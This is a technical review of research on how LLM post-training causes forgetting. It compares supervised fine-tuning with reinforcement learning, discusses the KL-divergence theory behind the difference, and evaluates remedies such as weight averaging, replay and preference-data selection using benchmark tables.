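In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text, on seven sets of questions in turn. The sets covered school science, text in photographs, pictures taken by blind people, everyday scenes, geometry, pathology slides and computer-generated scenes. Training on each task started from the weights left by the previous one and used no data from earlier tasks.

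For reinforcement learning, Lai and colleagues based 90% of the reward on whether the result was correct and 10% on whether the answer followed the requested format. They tried three algorithms that differ mainly in what they compare an answer's reward with. GRPO compares it with the average reward of a group of eight answers, RLOO with the average reward of the other answers, and ReMax with the reward for the model's default answer.

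The table gives accuracy in percent. "Drop from best" is the average difference between a task's final score and its highest score at any point in the sequence. The last three columns show scores on general tests that the training did not target. MMMU has university-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro is a text exam, and POPE checks whether the model reports objects that aren't in a picture.

| Training | Seven tasks | Drop from best | MMMU | MMLU-Pro | POPE |
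|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.5 | – | 52.1 | 47.5 | 86.6 |
| SFT, all tasks at once | 62.9 | – | 47.8 | 33.2 | 84.9 |
| SFT, in sequence | 54.0 | 10.4 | 40.1 | 30.6 | 81.4 |
| GRPO, in sequence | 60.0 | 2.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 | 88.5 |
| RLOO, in sequence | 59.6 | 2.1 | 53.7 | 45.1 | 88.2 |
| ReMax, in sequence | 53.9 | 3.8 | 48.7 | 35.4 | 85.2 |

Sequential SFT cut the MMMU score by 12.0 points, while GRPO raised it by 2.1. Training on the tasks in sequence can't explain all of SFT's loss, because SFT on all seven at once still cut MMMU by 4.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, training in sequence made little difference, as sequential SFT lost 16.9 points and joint SFT lost 14.3.

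The general scores above come from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. When Lai and colleagues asked for a direct answer instead, joint SFT lost only 0.6 points on MMMU, and ReMax's 12.1-point loss on MMLU-Pro became a 1.0-point gain. So some of these models had lost part of their ability to work through a problem, but not necessarily the knowledge needed to solve it.

The geometry results support the same conclusion. Geometry was one of the seven training tasks, yet the model's score on it fell from 37.7% to 20.2% with SFT. With GRPO, the model finished at 38.4%, but at only 23.8% when Lai and colleagues trained it without step-by-step reasoning. Learning to give answers without reasoning may therefore cause some of SFT's damage. Lai and colleagues also cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which models forgot less during SFT when the examples included reasoning.

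GRPO was stable, but it learned less than sequential SFT on pathology slides. The starting model scored 21.8%, GRPO reached 41.3%, and sequential SFT reached 62.2%. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already sometimes produces, so it teaches unfamiliar facts slowly.

The pattern held in smaller tests with other models and with text alone. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned school mathematics and then medical exam questions. Its final mathematics score was 71.3% with SFT and 84.2% with GRPO. A weakness of the main comparison is that SFT ran at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and reinforcement learning at 10⁻⁶. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so SFT took much bigger steps.

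### On-policy data as the cause

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen assistants on one task at a time: following instructions (IFEval), academic knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, along with competition mathematics and two sets of safety questions. They list one learning rate per model rather than one per training method.

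Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task and then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is a slight improvement. The SFT examples were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
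| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT taught instruction following better than GRPO did, but it harmed the models' other abilities far more. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, compared with 42.0% after GRPO on the same task.

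SFT on another model's answers might do harm simply because they differ from what the trained model would write. Chen and colleagues therefore tried SFT on correct answers that each model had written itself before training. This often did no better than using a larger model's answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU, its other scores dropped by 34.6 points with its own answers, 28.9 with the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. On instruction following, the drops were 6.9, 26.2 and 1.6 points.

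GRPO differs from SFT in three ways: the current model writes the answers, a KL penalty is applied, and each answer's influence depends on how it compares with the others in its group. Chen and colleagues removed the last two in turn. Removing the KL penalty barely changed the balance between gains on the new task and drops on other tasks, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. They then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, and the model learned less but still forgot little.

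The remaining factor was the source of the answers, which the researchers tested by making SFT more on-policy. At the start of each pass through the prompts, the latest model wrote new answers, and SFT continued on the correct ones. This version matched or beat ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, with mild or no forgetting. SFT on answers collected during a GRPO run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

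*RL's Razor* reports a similar test on chemistry questions, comparing four methods to separate the effect of fresh answers from the effect of using wrong ones. GRPO and a variant of REINFORCE both train on fresh answers, but GRPO also penalises wrong answers, while the REINFORCE variant uses only correct ones. SFT trains on fixed, correct answers, and SimPO, a preference method, trains on fixed pairs of correct and wrong answers. Both methods with fresh answers preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than the two with fixed answers, so the penalty on wrong answers does not explain the difference.

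Lai and colleagues favour another explanation. GRPO learns from differences in reward, so it makes no update if all eight answers to a question earn the same reward. It therefore skips the questions that the model has mastered and those it can't yet answer, whereas SFT keeps updating on all of them. But REINFORCE does update on mastered questions, and it caused little forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Lai and colleagues also tried removing the questions that the model never got right before training. They suggest that these questions only add noise, in which case removing them should have helped, but the average drop from best grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

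Refreshed SFT amounts to a series of short continued rounds, and it did less damage than a single round with two passes over fixed answers. More rounds therefore don't have to cause more forgetting if each one uses new answers from the current model. However, these runs stopped once they had matched SFT's accuracy, so they provide little evidence about the long chains of self-training in which performance eventually declined.

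### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Most explanations of why fresh answers help rely on KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The average is over answers drawn from p. Researchers call the divergence forward when the fixed distribution comes first and reverse when the model being trained comes first.

SFT minimises the forward divergence from the example answers to the model, so the model pays for every example that it finds improbable. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse divergence, as a rearrangement of its objective shows:

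$$E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and π* is the ideal reweighted model that DPO also relies on. Training does not change the constant Z, so raising the left side brings π closer to π*.

A model can change less when it learns from its own answers than when it imitates a teacher. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the starting model gives answer A 30% of the time, answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 60%. One way to become perfectly accurate is to drop the wrong answers and keep the ratio of A to B, which gives 75% A and 25% B. Each correct answer is then 2.5 times as likely as before, and the reverse KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. A model trained to imitate a teacher that always answers B would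 be just as accurate, but its divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

The first of these is as close to the starting model as a perfectly accurate model can be. *RL's Razor* proves that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this closest solution, even without a KL penalty, if the set of possible models has a certain geometric shape. Neural networks generally lack that shape, as the researchers acknowledge. In practice, training may reinforce A more than B because the model samples A more often. Even if the model ended up always answering A, the divergence would be ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, well below 2.30.

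Reverse divergence can cause less forgetting than forward divergence, although the usual intuition is that forward divergence should make a model spread out to cover everything while reverse divergence lets it settle on one peak and abandon the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this with simple bell curves. The target had an old peak with 75% of the probability and a new peak with 25%. When the model was a single bell curve on the old peak, the reverse method forgot slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak compared with 0.64 for the forward method. When the model had two curves, the reverse method moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the other nearly intact, while the forward method lost 0.12 of the old overlap.

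A language model can produce many kinds of answer, so the second case is probably the better comparison. But in the simulation, the reverse method also began to cause forgetting when the new peak was far from anything the model already produced.

### How well divergence predicts forgetting

*RL's Razor* goes further and claims that divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. The researchers trained a small network to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many different solutions were equally accurate. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

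The forward divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the digits, predicted forgetting best, with a quadratic fit giving an R² of 0.96. The reverse divergence reached 0.93, while several measures of change in the weights reached only 0.34 to 0.58. For language models, the R² for forward divergence was 0.71.

The theorem in the same paper and the example with answers A and B both use the reverse direction. In the forward direction, both solutions would be infinitely far from the starting model, because they give zero probability to wrong answers that the starting model sometimes gave. If each kept 1% for wrong answers, and the imitator also kept 1% for A, the forward divergences would be 2.09 and 3.25 nats, which is the same ranking as in the reverse direction.

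An experiment with the digits supports the claim that forgetting depends more on how far the network moves from its starting point than on the training algorithm. The researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point and used them for SFT. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning produced the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

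Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and the drop on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation. GRPO had the smallest divergences and the smallest drops, but between the two kinds of SFT, smaller divergence did not always go with less forgetting. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on MMLU, SFT on its own old answers produced a smaller divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but caused more forgetting.

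Divergence predicts lost capability even less reliably across different tasks. A small Qwen model had a divergence of 34.9 after GRPO on Countdown and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After SFT on its own MMLU answers, its divergence was only 3.0, but it lost 14.0 points. Divergence may therefore help a developer choose between training runs on the same task, but a given divergence does not correspond to a fixed loss of capability.

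A stronger KL penalty also won't necessarily prevent forgetting. Raising the penalty a hundredfold in InstructGPT never fully restored its reading scores. *RL's Razor* acknowledges that it does not explain how a large shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge.

### A theory of how old behaviour disappears

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models forgetting mathematically, using a model with two kinds of output, old and new. Ideally, the old behaviour makes up a share α of the output. During training its share is w, and the model can lose the old behaviour either because w shrinks to zero or because the behaviour itself becomes distorted.

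In the simplest version, the old and new outputs never overlap. SFT on new examples then minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q)=\log\frac{1}{1-w}+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}})$$

where q is the whole model and q_new is its version of the new behaviour. The first term is 1.39 nats when w is 75%, 0.69 when w is 50%, and zero when w is zero. Training therefore keeps reducing w until nothing old remains, even if the model already represents both behaviours perfectly. The examples never include the old behaviour, so giving it any probability only raises the loss.

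For reinforcement learning, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use the reverse divergence from the model to the ideal mixture. The part that depends on w is

$$w\log\frac{w}{\alpha}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha}$$

This loss is zero at w = α and positive everywhere else. If the ideal share is 75%, the loss is 0.14 nats for a model that has dropped to 50% and 1.39 nats for one that has dropped to zero, so training moves the share back towards 75%. When the two behaviours are modelled as overlapping bell curves, learning the new one can also distort the old one, but the distortion shrinks exponentially as the curves move apart.

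These theorems compare different targets as well as different directions of divergence. The target for reinforcement learning includes the old behaviour by assumption, and the SFT data does not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's formulas show that the forward divergence from the ideal mixture is also smallest at w = α. In this theory, the model keeps the old behaviour because the target contains it. A KL penalty can supply such a target, since it keeps the model close to its starting point, but the theory doesn't explain why models forgot so little in experiments without a penalty.

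In the same analysis, a model trained with TTT-Discover, a recent method that uses nearly on-policy data and strongly favours the highest rewards, can still lose its old behaviour if it isn't tied closely enough to the starting model. An important limitation of the theory is that it doesn't account for different prompts. A language model has a separate probability distribution over answers for each prompt, so training on a chemistry question can interfere with the response to a French sentence only through shared weights.

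### A smaller learning rate

SFT may look worse than it has to because researchers set the learning rate too high. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained three small assistant models on about 10,000 medical calculations with the reasoning included, such as working out a patient's stroke risk from a short note. The table compares two learning rates, with scores in percent. "General" is the average score for instruction following, school mathematics and programming.

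| Model | Medical, 10⁻⁶ | Medical, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, 10⁻⁶ | General, 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

The lower rate lowered the score on the medical task by 2.4 points but preserved 31 points of general performance. Lin and colleagues note that it did not eliminate the loss of general performance in every case.

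They also derive an upper limit on the harm. If training has to improve the model's fit to the new data by an amount Δ, the loss of fit on general data is at most

$$k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, which is consistent with some loss remaining at low rates. Because this is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that larger steps must do more harm.

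A second theorem shows that the more improbable tokens each example contains, the smaller the steps must be to keep the harm within a given limit. In a test on shopping searches, a model trained only on the final labels tolerated the higher learning rate, while one also trained on written reasoning did not. This fits de la Fuente and Conmy's finding that ignoring Claude's least probable tokens preserved much of Qwen's science score. It may also help to explain the advantage of on-policy data, since a model seldom writes text to which it assigns very low probability. When Lin and colleagues gave improbable tokens less weight at the higher rate, the general average rose from 38.1% to 50.2% and the medical score fell by less than 2 points.

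These results weaken the case against SFT in the studies that favour reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues' main experiment used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for SFT, and the language-model runs for *RL's Razor* used 10⁻⁵ or more. Both are at least ten times the gentle rate. The *RL's Razor* runs also used a Qwen model of the same size and family as one that Lin and colleagues tested.

Still, the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the reinforcement learning runs in *RL's Razor* also used rates of 10⁻⁵ and above, and those models kept their earlier abilities. Large steps seem to cause forgetting mainly when the model trains on fixed answers. Lowering the rate can also limit how well the model learns the new task. When Chen and colleagues cut the rate for SFT on a model's own answers from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the model forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task,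 even with ten passes instead of two.

The length of training also matters. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through SFT on competition mathematics. They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and measured its loss on worked solutions it had not trained on.

| Training steps | MATH accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Loss on unseen solutions |
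|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 1.88 |
| 500 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 61.2 | 49.5 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 62.4 | 45.2 | 0.98 |

The last 3,000 steps raised the mathematics score by 1.2 points and lowered the science score by 4.3. Khan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a growing mismatch between a changing model and fixed answers, citing the rise in loss on unseen solutions after step 1,000. But about two thirds of the decline in science happened before then, while that loss was still falling. A developer who stopped training at the lowest loss would have avoided only the last third or so of the decline.

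Their study is also the closest to an independent replication in 2026, and it supports the original ranking. They trained models on answers from ten checkpoints saved during an earlier SFT run, which keeps the examples closer to what the model would write at each point. This method preserved more general capability than ordinary SFT or repeated SFT on fresh answers, but reinforcement learning preserved the most.

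### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also damage skills that it doesn't train. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual reasoning problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. The model's score fell from 65.1 to 57.6 on LISA, where it must pick out the part of an image that a question refers to, and by about a point on a test of reading text in images. Its scores rose on the other seven benchmarks, including from 9.5 to 24.9 on one of visual mathematics.

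The average over the nine tests therefore went up while one skill clearly got worse. Mixing general data into the training kept the LISA score at around 65, and Phan and colleagues based their replay method, RECAP, on that result. They also found that most public reasoning models were worse at perception than the models they were trained from. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose developers had rewarded a wider range of tasks, was an exception and stayed close to its starting point.

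This fits the earlier experiments better than it first appears to. Lai and colleagues' model lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro after training with ReMax. When they used GRPO without a KL penalty, the model kept its average score on the seven trained tasks, but training became unstable and they had to restart it from earlier checkpoints. The finished model's POPE score with step-by-step prompts was 74.2%, down from 86.6%, so it was much more likely to describe objects that weren't there. The KL penalty may therefore have protected a general skill, even though it did little to protect the tasks in the sequence.

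Rising scores can also mislead. In another experiment by Phan and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 6% on multiple-choice science questions before training and 65% after reinforcement learning on a general mix of data. Random guessing would have scored higher than 6%, so the starting model was probably giving answers in a form that the scoring software couldn't read. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the right format, and better formatting can raise a test score enough to hide a loss of knowledge or skill.

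SFT's losses are just as uneven. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports how SFT on LIMO, the small set of worked mathematics solutions, affected Llama 3 8B on the subjects of MMLU-Pro. The model lost 12.0% in engineering, 5.7% in physics and 0.1% in business. Comparing the two methods on business alone would therefore have shown almost no loss from SFT.

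## Averaging, replay and data selection as remedies

On-policy training and small learning rates reduce forgetting by changing how a model learns. A developer can also reduce it by averaging the trained weights with older ones, mixing general data into the training (replay), or leaving out the examples that do the most harm.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared many such remedies on the same model. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, partly because its pretraining data is public and they needed that data to test replay. They fine-tuned it on shared chatbot conversations, then trained it on Anthropic's preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For this second step, they mainly used rejection sampling. Each of the ten iterations continued from the latest weights and used 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts.

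The tests covered common sense (four multiple-choice benchmarks), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. Declines in score are relative to the SFT model, so they exclude any damage that SFT had already done to the base model.

As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores first improved and then declined. The iterations were in effect short continued rounds of post-training, and the early gains in common sense did not predict the later decline.

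### Comparing remedies on one curve

Almost any remedy prevents forgetting if a developer applies it strongly enough, because a model that hardly trains hardly forgets. Lin and colleagues therefore ran each remedy at several strengths and plotted the reward against the benchmark scores. The better remedy is the one whose curve shows more retained ability at the same reward. They compared:

- stopping after two, four, six or eight iterations
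- penalising the distance between the new weights and the SFT weights
- LoRA
- distillation, which penalises differences between the new model's output probabilities and the SFT model's
- averaging the weights before and after preference training, or keeping a moving average during it
- replaying pretraining text
- a stronger KL penalty, tested with PPO

All the remedies tested with rejection sampling reduced the loss of ability but also lowered the reward. Simple averaging after training gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the other remedies, and it clearly beat the KL penalty.

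Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The largest replay set had about 1.6 billion tokens, four times as many as the preference-training data. That is only 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining, and the paper gives even lower figures. A random sample that small may contain too few examples of some skills to preserve them. Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training also reversed only part of the loss in translation performance.

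### How averaging works

If θ₀ stands for the weights before preference training and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

For example, if training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.60, an α of 0.2 would set it to 0.52. The calculation needs no further training, so a developer can try many values of α on a finished model.

Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2 and report that it reduced forgetting without hurting alignment. That result is surprising because, by their formula, this value keeps only a fifth of the change that preference training made. It also seems hard to reconcile with their finding that the remedies lowered the reward.

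Their explanation is that the two models may rely on different clues. One model might recognise a dog by its shape and another by the texture of its fur, and a model that uses both is less likely to fail when one clue misleads. In their simplified theory, each model uses n clues, of which they share n_o. If the two models have similar tasks, the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with

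$$\frac{2n^2}{n+n_o}$$

clues. With 20 clues each, this comes to 40 if they share none, about 27 if they share ten, and 20 if they share all of them. If the tasks have nothing in common, averaging brings no gain.

The theory suggests that averaging should help most in a network's early layers, which process basic language features that many tasks need. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved the reward and the benchmark scores.

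They then developed a version that divides the network into three blocks, each with its own α. It holds the mean of the three values fixed and chooses the combination that gives the highest probability to about 2,000 high-reward answers from the preference-trained model. This requires no data from the abilities it is meant to protect. The curve was consistently better than with a single α. Using six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than using three.

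On Zephyr-7B-β, a public chat model trained with DPO, the layered version raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, or about ten more wins in 805 comparisons. These are small gains, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the alignment tax.

### When averaging makes a model worse

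Harmon and colleagues had much less success with averaging. They mixed each of three 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoint it had started from. OpenThinker and OpenThinker3 started from Qwen2.5 Instruct and were trained on long-form reasoning, while Qwen2.5-Coder started from the Qwen2.5 base model and was further pretrained on code. The table gives average accuracy on MMLU in percent, corrected for guessing. The starting model's score varies slightly because the comparisons do not all cover the same questions.

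| Model | Starting model | Trained model | Mix with 20% starting weights | Mix with 80% starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker | 66.1 | 60.0 | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| OpenThinker3 | 64 to 68 | 64 to 67 | 24.9 | 31.7 |

For OpenThinker, the 80% mix had a higher average score than both original models and kept most of the gain in mathematics, scoring 70.1% compared with 65.3% before reasoning training and 72.1% after it. The 20% mix scored only 63.1% in mathematics, below both original models. For OpenThinker3, both mixes performed very badly. The merged models often repeated words or phrases, typically without giving a final answer.

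The results for Coder are harder to interpret because the published tables seem to mislabel the comparison model. The heading names the base model, but the scores under it match Coder's. If they are Coder's scores, mixing in 20% of the base weights lowered accuracy across all the benchmarks from 58.0% to 56.0%, and mixing in 80% lowered it to 53.9%.

Harmon and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that they merged only two checkpoints, while earlier research often merged eight or more. This can't be the whole reason, because Lin and colleagues also merged only two, and the successful OpenThinker mix was made from two as well.

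The other possible explanation is that training had moved the weights too far. A mixture lies on the straight line between two sets of weights, and neither training run tested the points in between. Those points probably work if the two models are close together, but if they are far apart, the line may cross a region where the network produces nonsense, as seems to have happened with OpenThinker3. The theory of shared clues can't describe such a collapse, because in that theory the averaged model never does worse than either original model on that model's own task.

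Distance is the more plausible explanation, but Harmon and colleagues did not test it. They could have tested it directly by saving checkpoints throughout OpenThinker3's training and averaging each one with the starting weights. If distance is the cause, early checkpoints should mix well and later ones badly.

The two studies also averaged weights after different kinds of training. The favourable results came after fairly short preference training, and the failures came after long reasoning training and continued pretraining on code. Averaging therefore seems worth trying after a round of preference tuning, but a developer can't assume that mixing in even a small share of the old weights is harmless.

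### Replay with changing weights

RECAP, Phan and colleagues' replay method, doesn't require the original pretraining data. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they combined visual reasoning problems with other public data, including RefCOCO, in which the model locates an object from a description, and a dataset for reading text in images. They used reinforcement learning on the reasoning problems and ordinary supervised training on some of the other data.

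Mixing such different kinds of training raises the question of how much each should count. RECAP adjusts this during training. For each objective k, it compares the average loss over the latest window of steps, μ_k, with the average over the window before, μ̃_k. It also measures how much the loss fluctuated, σ_k. The objective's priority and weight are

$$s_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

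where K is the number of objectives and T, set to 5, controls how strongly the weights differ. An objective whose loss is falling or unstable gets more weight than one that has levelled off. The model soon learns to use the required answer format, for instance, so the format reward loses priority and the accuracy of the reasoning gains it.

The formula has a weakness as a guard against forgetting, because it gives slightly less weight to a skill that is getting worse than to one that has levelled off. If the loss on a general skill rises steadily from one window to the next, the first term falls below one. A rise in loss from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a priority of about 0.90, compared with 1.00 for a skill that has levelled off.

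The weights also have little effect at this setting. Later in training, the format reward had a priority of about 1.0 and the reasoning reward about 1.3, which makes the reasoning reward's weight only 6% larger.

Even so, RECAP did better than replay with equal weights on all nine benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model. These are five of them:

| Training | LISA (finding part of an image) | OCRBench v2 (text in images) | VizWiz (everyday photographs) | MathVision | MathVerse |
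|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.1 | 39.5 | 50.8 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 62.5 | 24.9 | 40.7 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 54.1 | 22.1 | 36.1 |
| Replay, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 53.1 | 18.4 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 62.0 | 25.1 | 40.8 |

Replay with equal weights prevented the loss on LISA but scored 4.6 points lower on MathVerse than training on reasoning alone. Adding a KL penalty preserved text reading better but lowered the mathematics scores further. RECAP avoided both losses. Its weights seem to vary little late in training, so the size of its advantage is hard to explain, and repeated runs would help to rule out chance.

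The choice of replay data probably matters more than the table can show. Practice at locating objects in RefCOCO is close to what LISA tests, so the results are good evidence that replay protects skills the replayed data covers, but weaker evidence about skills it leaves out.

Phan and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, using only reinforcement learning. Replacing equal weights with RECAP raised the score on a test of spatial reasoning from 44.6 to 55.2, on science questions from 64.9 to 71.6, and on MMMU from 39.4 to 42.4. RECAP also matched or beat MoDoMoDo, a method that trains several trial models to predict the best data mixture, on all six benchmarks. Because the experiment included no model trained on reasoning alone, and every method beat the starting model on every test, it shows that RECAP can balance several objectives but not that it prevented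 any forgetting.

### Choosing which preferences to train on

Some preference pairs may do more damage than others. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) propose BALIGN, which scores the pairs before DPO and keeps only those with the lowest risk.

They define forgetting as the drop in a model's average score on five benchmarks: MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K. Gains on one benchmark can therefore cancel losses on another, which Harmon and colleagues object to. They define alignment gain as the increase in the share of test pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. A model can improve at ranking existing answers in this way without writing better ones.

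BALIGN combines three measures of risk:

- **How strongly the starting model already favours one answer.** The method subtracts the rejected answer's average log-probability per token from the preferred answer's. A large difference in either direction is risky. If the model already favours the right answer, there is little to learn, and if it strongly favours the wrong one, correcting it takes a large change.
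- **The difference in length.** When one answer is much longer, the model may learn about length instead of quality.
- **Overlap in vocabulary with general tasks.** The method compares the words in the prompt and preferred answer with those in a sample of general-capability data, giving more importance to rare words.

It rescales each measure from 0 to 1, adds them up (with double weight on vocabulary for Qwen), and by default keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals.

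To test each measure separately, Kim and colleagues sorted Anthropic's preference data by that measure, divided it into fifths and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. Forgetting rose from 0.08 points in the safest fifth to 3.48 in the riskiest when they sorted by the starting model's preference, and from 0.38 to 2.19 when they sorted by length. Vocabulary overlap had no clear effect on forgetting, but alignment gain fell from 3.80 points in the fifth with the least overlap to 1.67 in the fifth with the most. This only partly fits their theory that shared vocabulary causes conflicting updates, which should also increase forgetting.

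The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 44,000 pairs for helpfulness and 43,000 for harmlessness. Each cell gives forgetting, then alignment gain, in percentage points.

| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
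| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

In every case, BALIGN led to less forgetting and more alignment gain than training on all the pairs. But training on a random 5% of the pairs achieved more than half of the reduction in forgetting, and nearly all of it for Llama on harmlessness, so most of the protection came from training on fewer pairs. Choosing the pairs carefully made a clearer difference to alignment, where it beat random selection by 1.5 to 4.9 points.

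Some of the remaining difference in forgetting comes from very few questions. For Llama on helpfulness, BALIGN's advantage over random selection was 1.23 points, and 1.10 of those came from solving nine more of HumanEval's 164 programming problems.

Kim and colleagues also took the general data for the vocabulary measure from the same benchmark datasets as the test questions, and tuned the method's settings on a held-out part of those datasets. The method's effect on abilities outside those five benchmarks, such as translation, is unknown.

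### Costs, and use over several rounds

Averaging requires the least compute of these remedies. A developer needs the older weights and enough tests to choose α, and usually has to accept a lower reward to retain general capability.

Replay requires more training. The largest replay set in the comparison by Lin and colleagues made the training data five times as large. RECAP's reweighting adds almost no computation, but the developer still has to find general data and devote part of the training to it.

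BALIGN reduces the compute needed for training. It runs the starting model over every pair once, and DPO then uses only a twentieth of them. However, someone has to collect 20 judgments for each one that the model trains on.

None of these papers applied its remedy over several full rounds. The closest test of averaging is an RLHF simulation by Wolf and colleagues. Starting each round from averaged weights worked less well in it than returning to the SFT model, but they didn't measure general capability. The closest case for replay is Llama 2-Chat. Meta pooled samples from earlier rounds, which restored the model's ability to rhyme, but published no figures.

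Over several rounds of post-training, the effect of averaging would depend heavily on which older weights the developer uses. If every round moves the weights one step in the same direction, and the developer averages equally with the weights from the start of that round, each round still adds half a step. After ten rounds, the model is five steps from the original. If the developer averages equally with the original model every time, the distance is 0.5 steps after one round, 0.75 after two, and never more than one. Averaging with the original limits the drift, but it also repeatedly removes part of what earlier rounds taught.

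BALIGN would need new scores each round, because its first measure depends on the model about to be trained, and DPO changes that model's preferences between answers. A pair that was safe in the first round could be risky in the second, because the model has already learned the preference in that pair.

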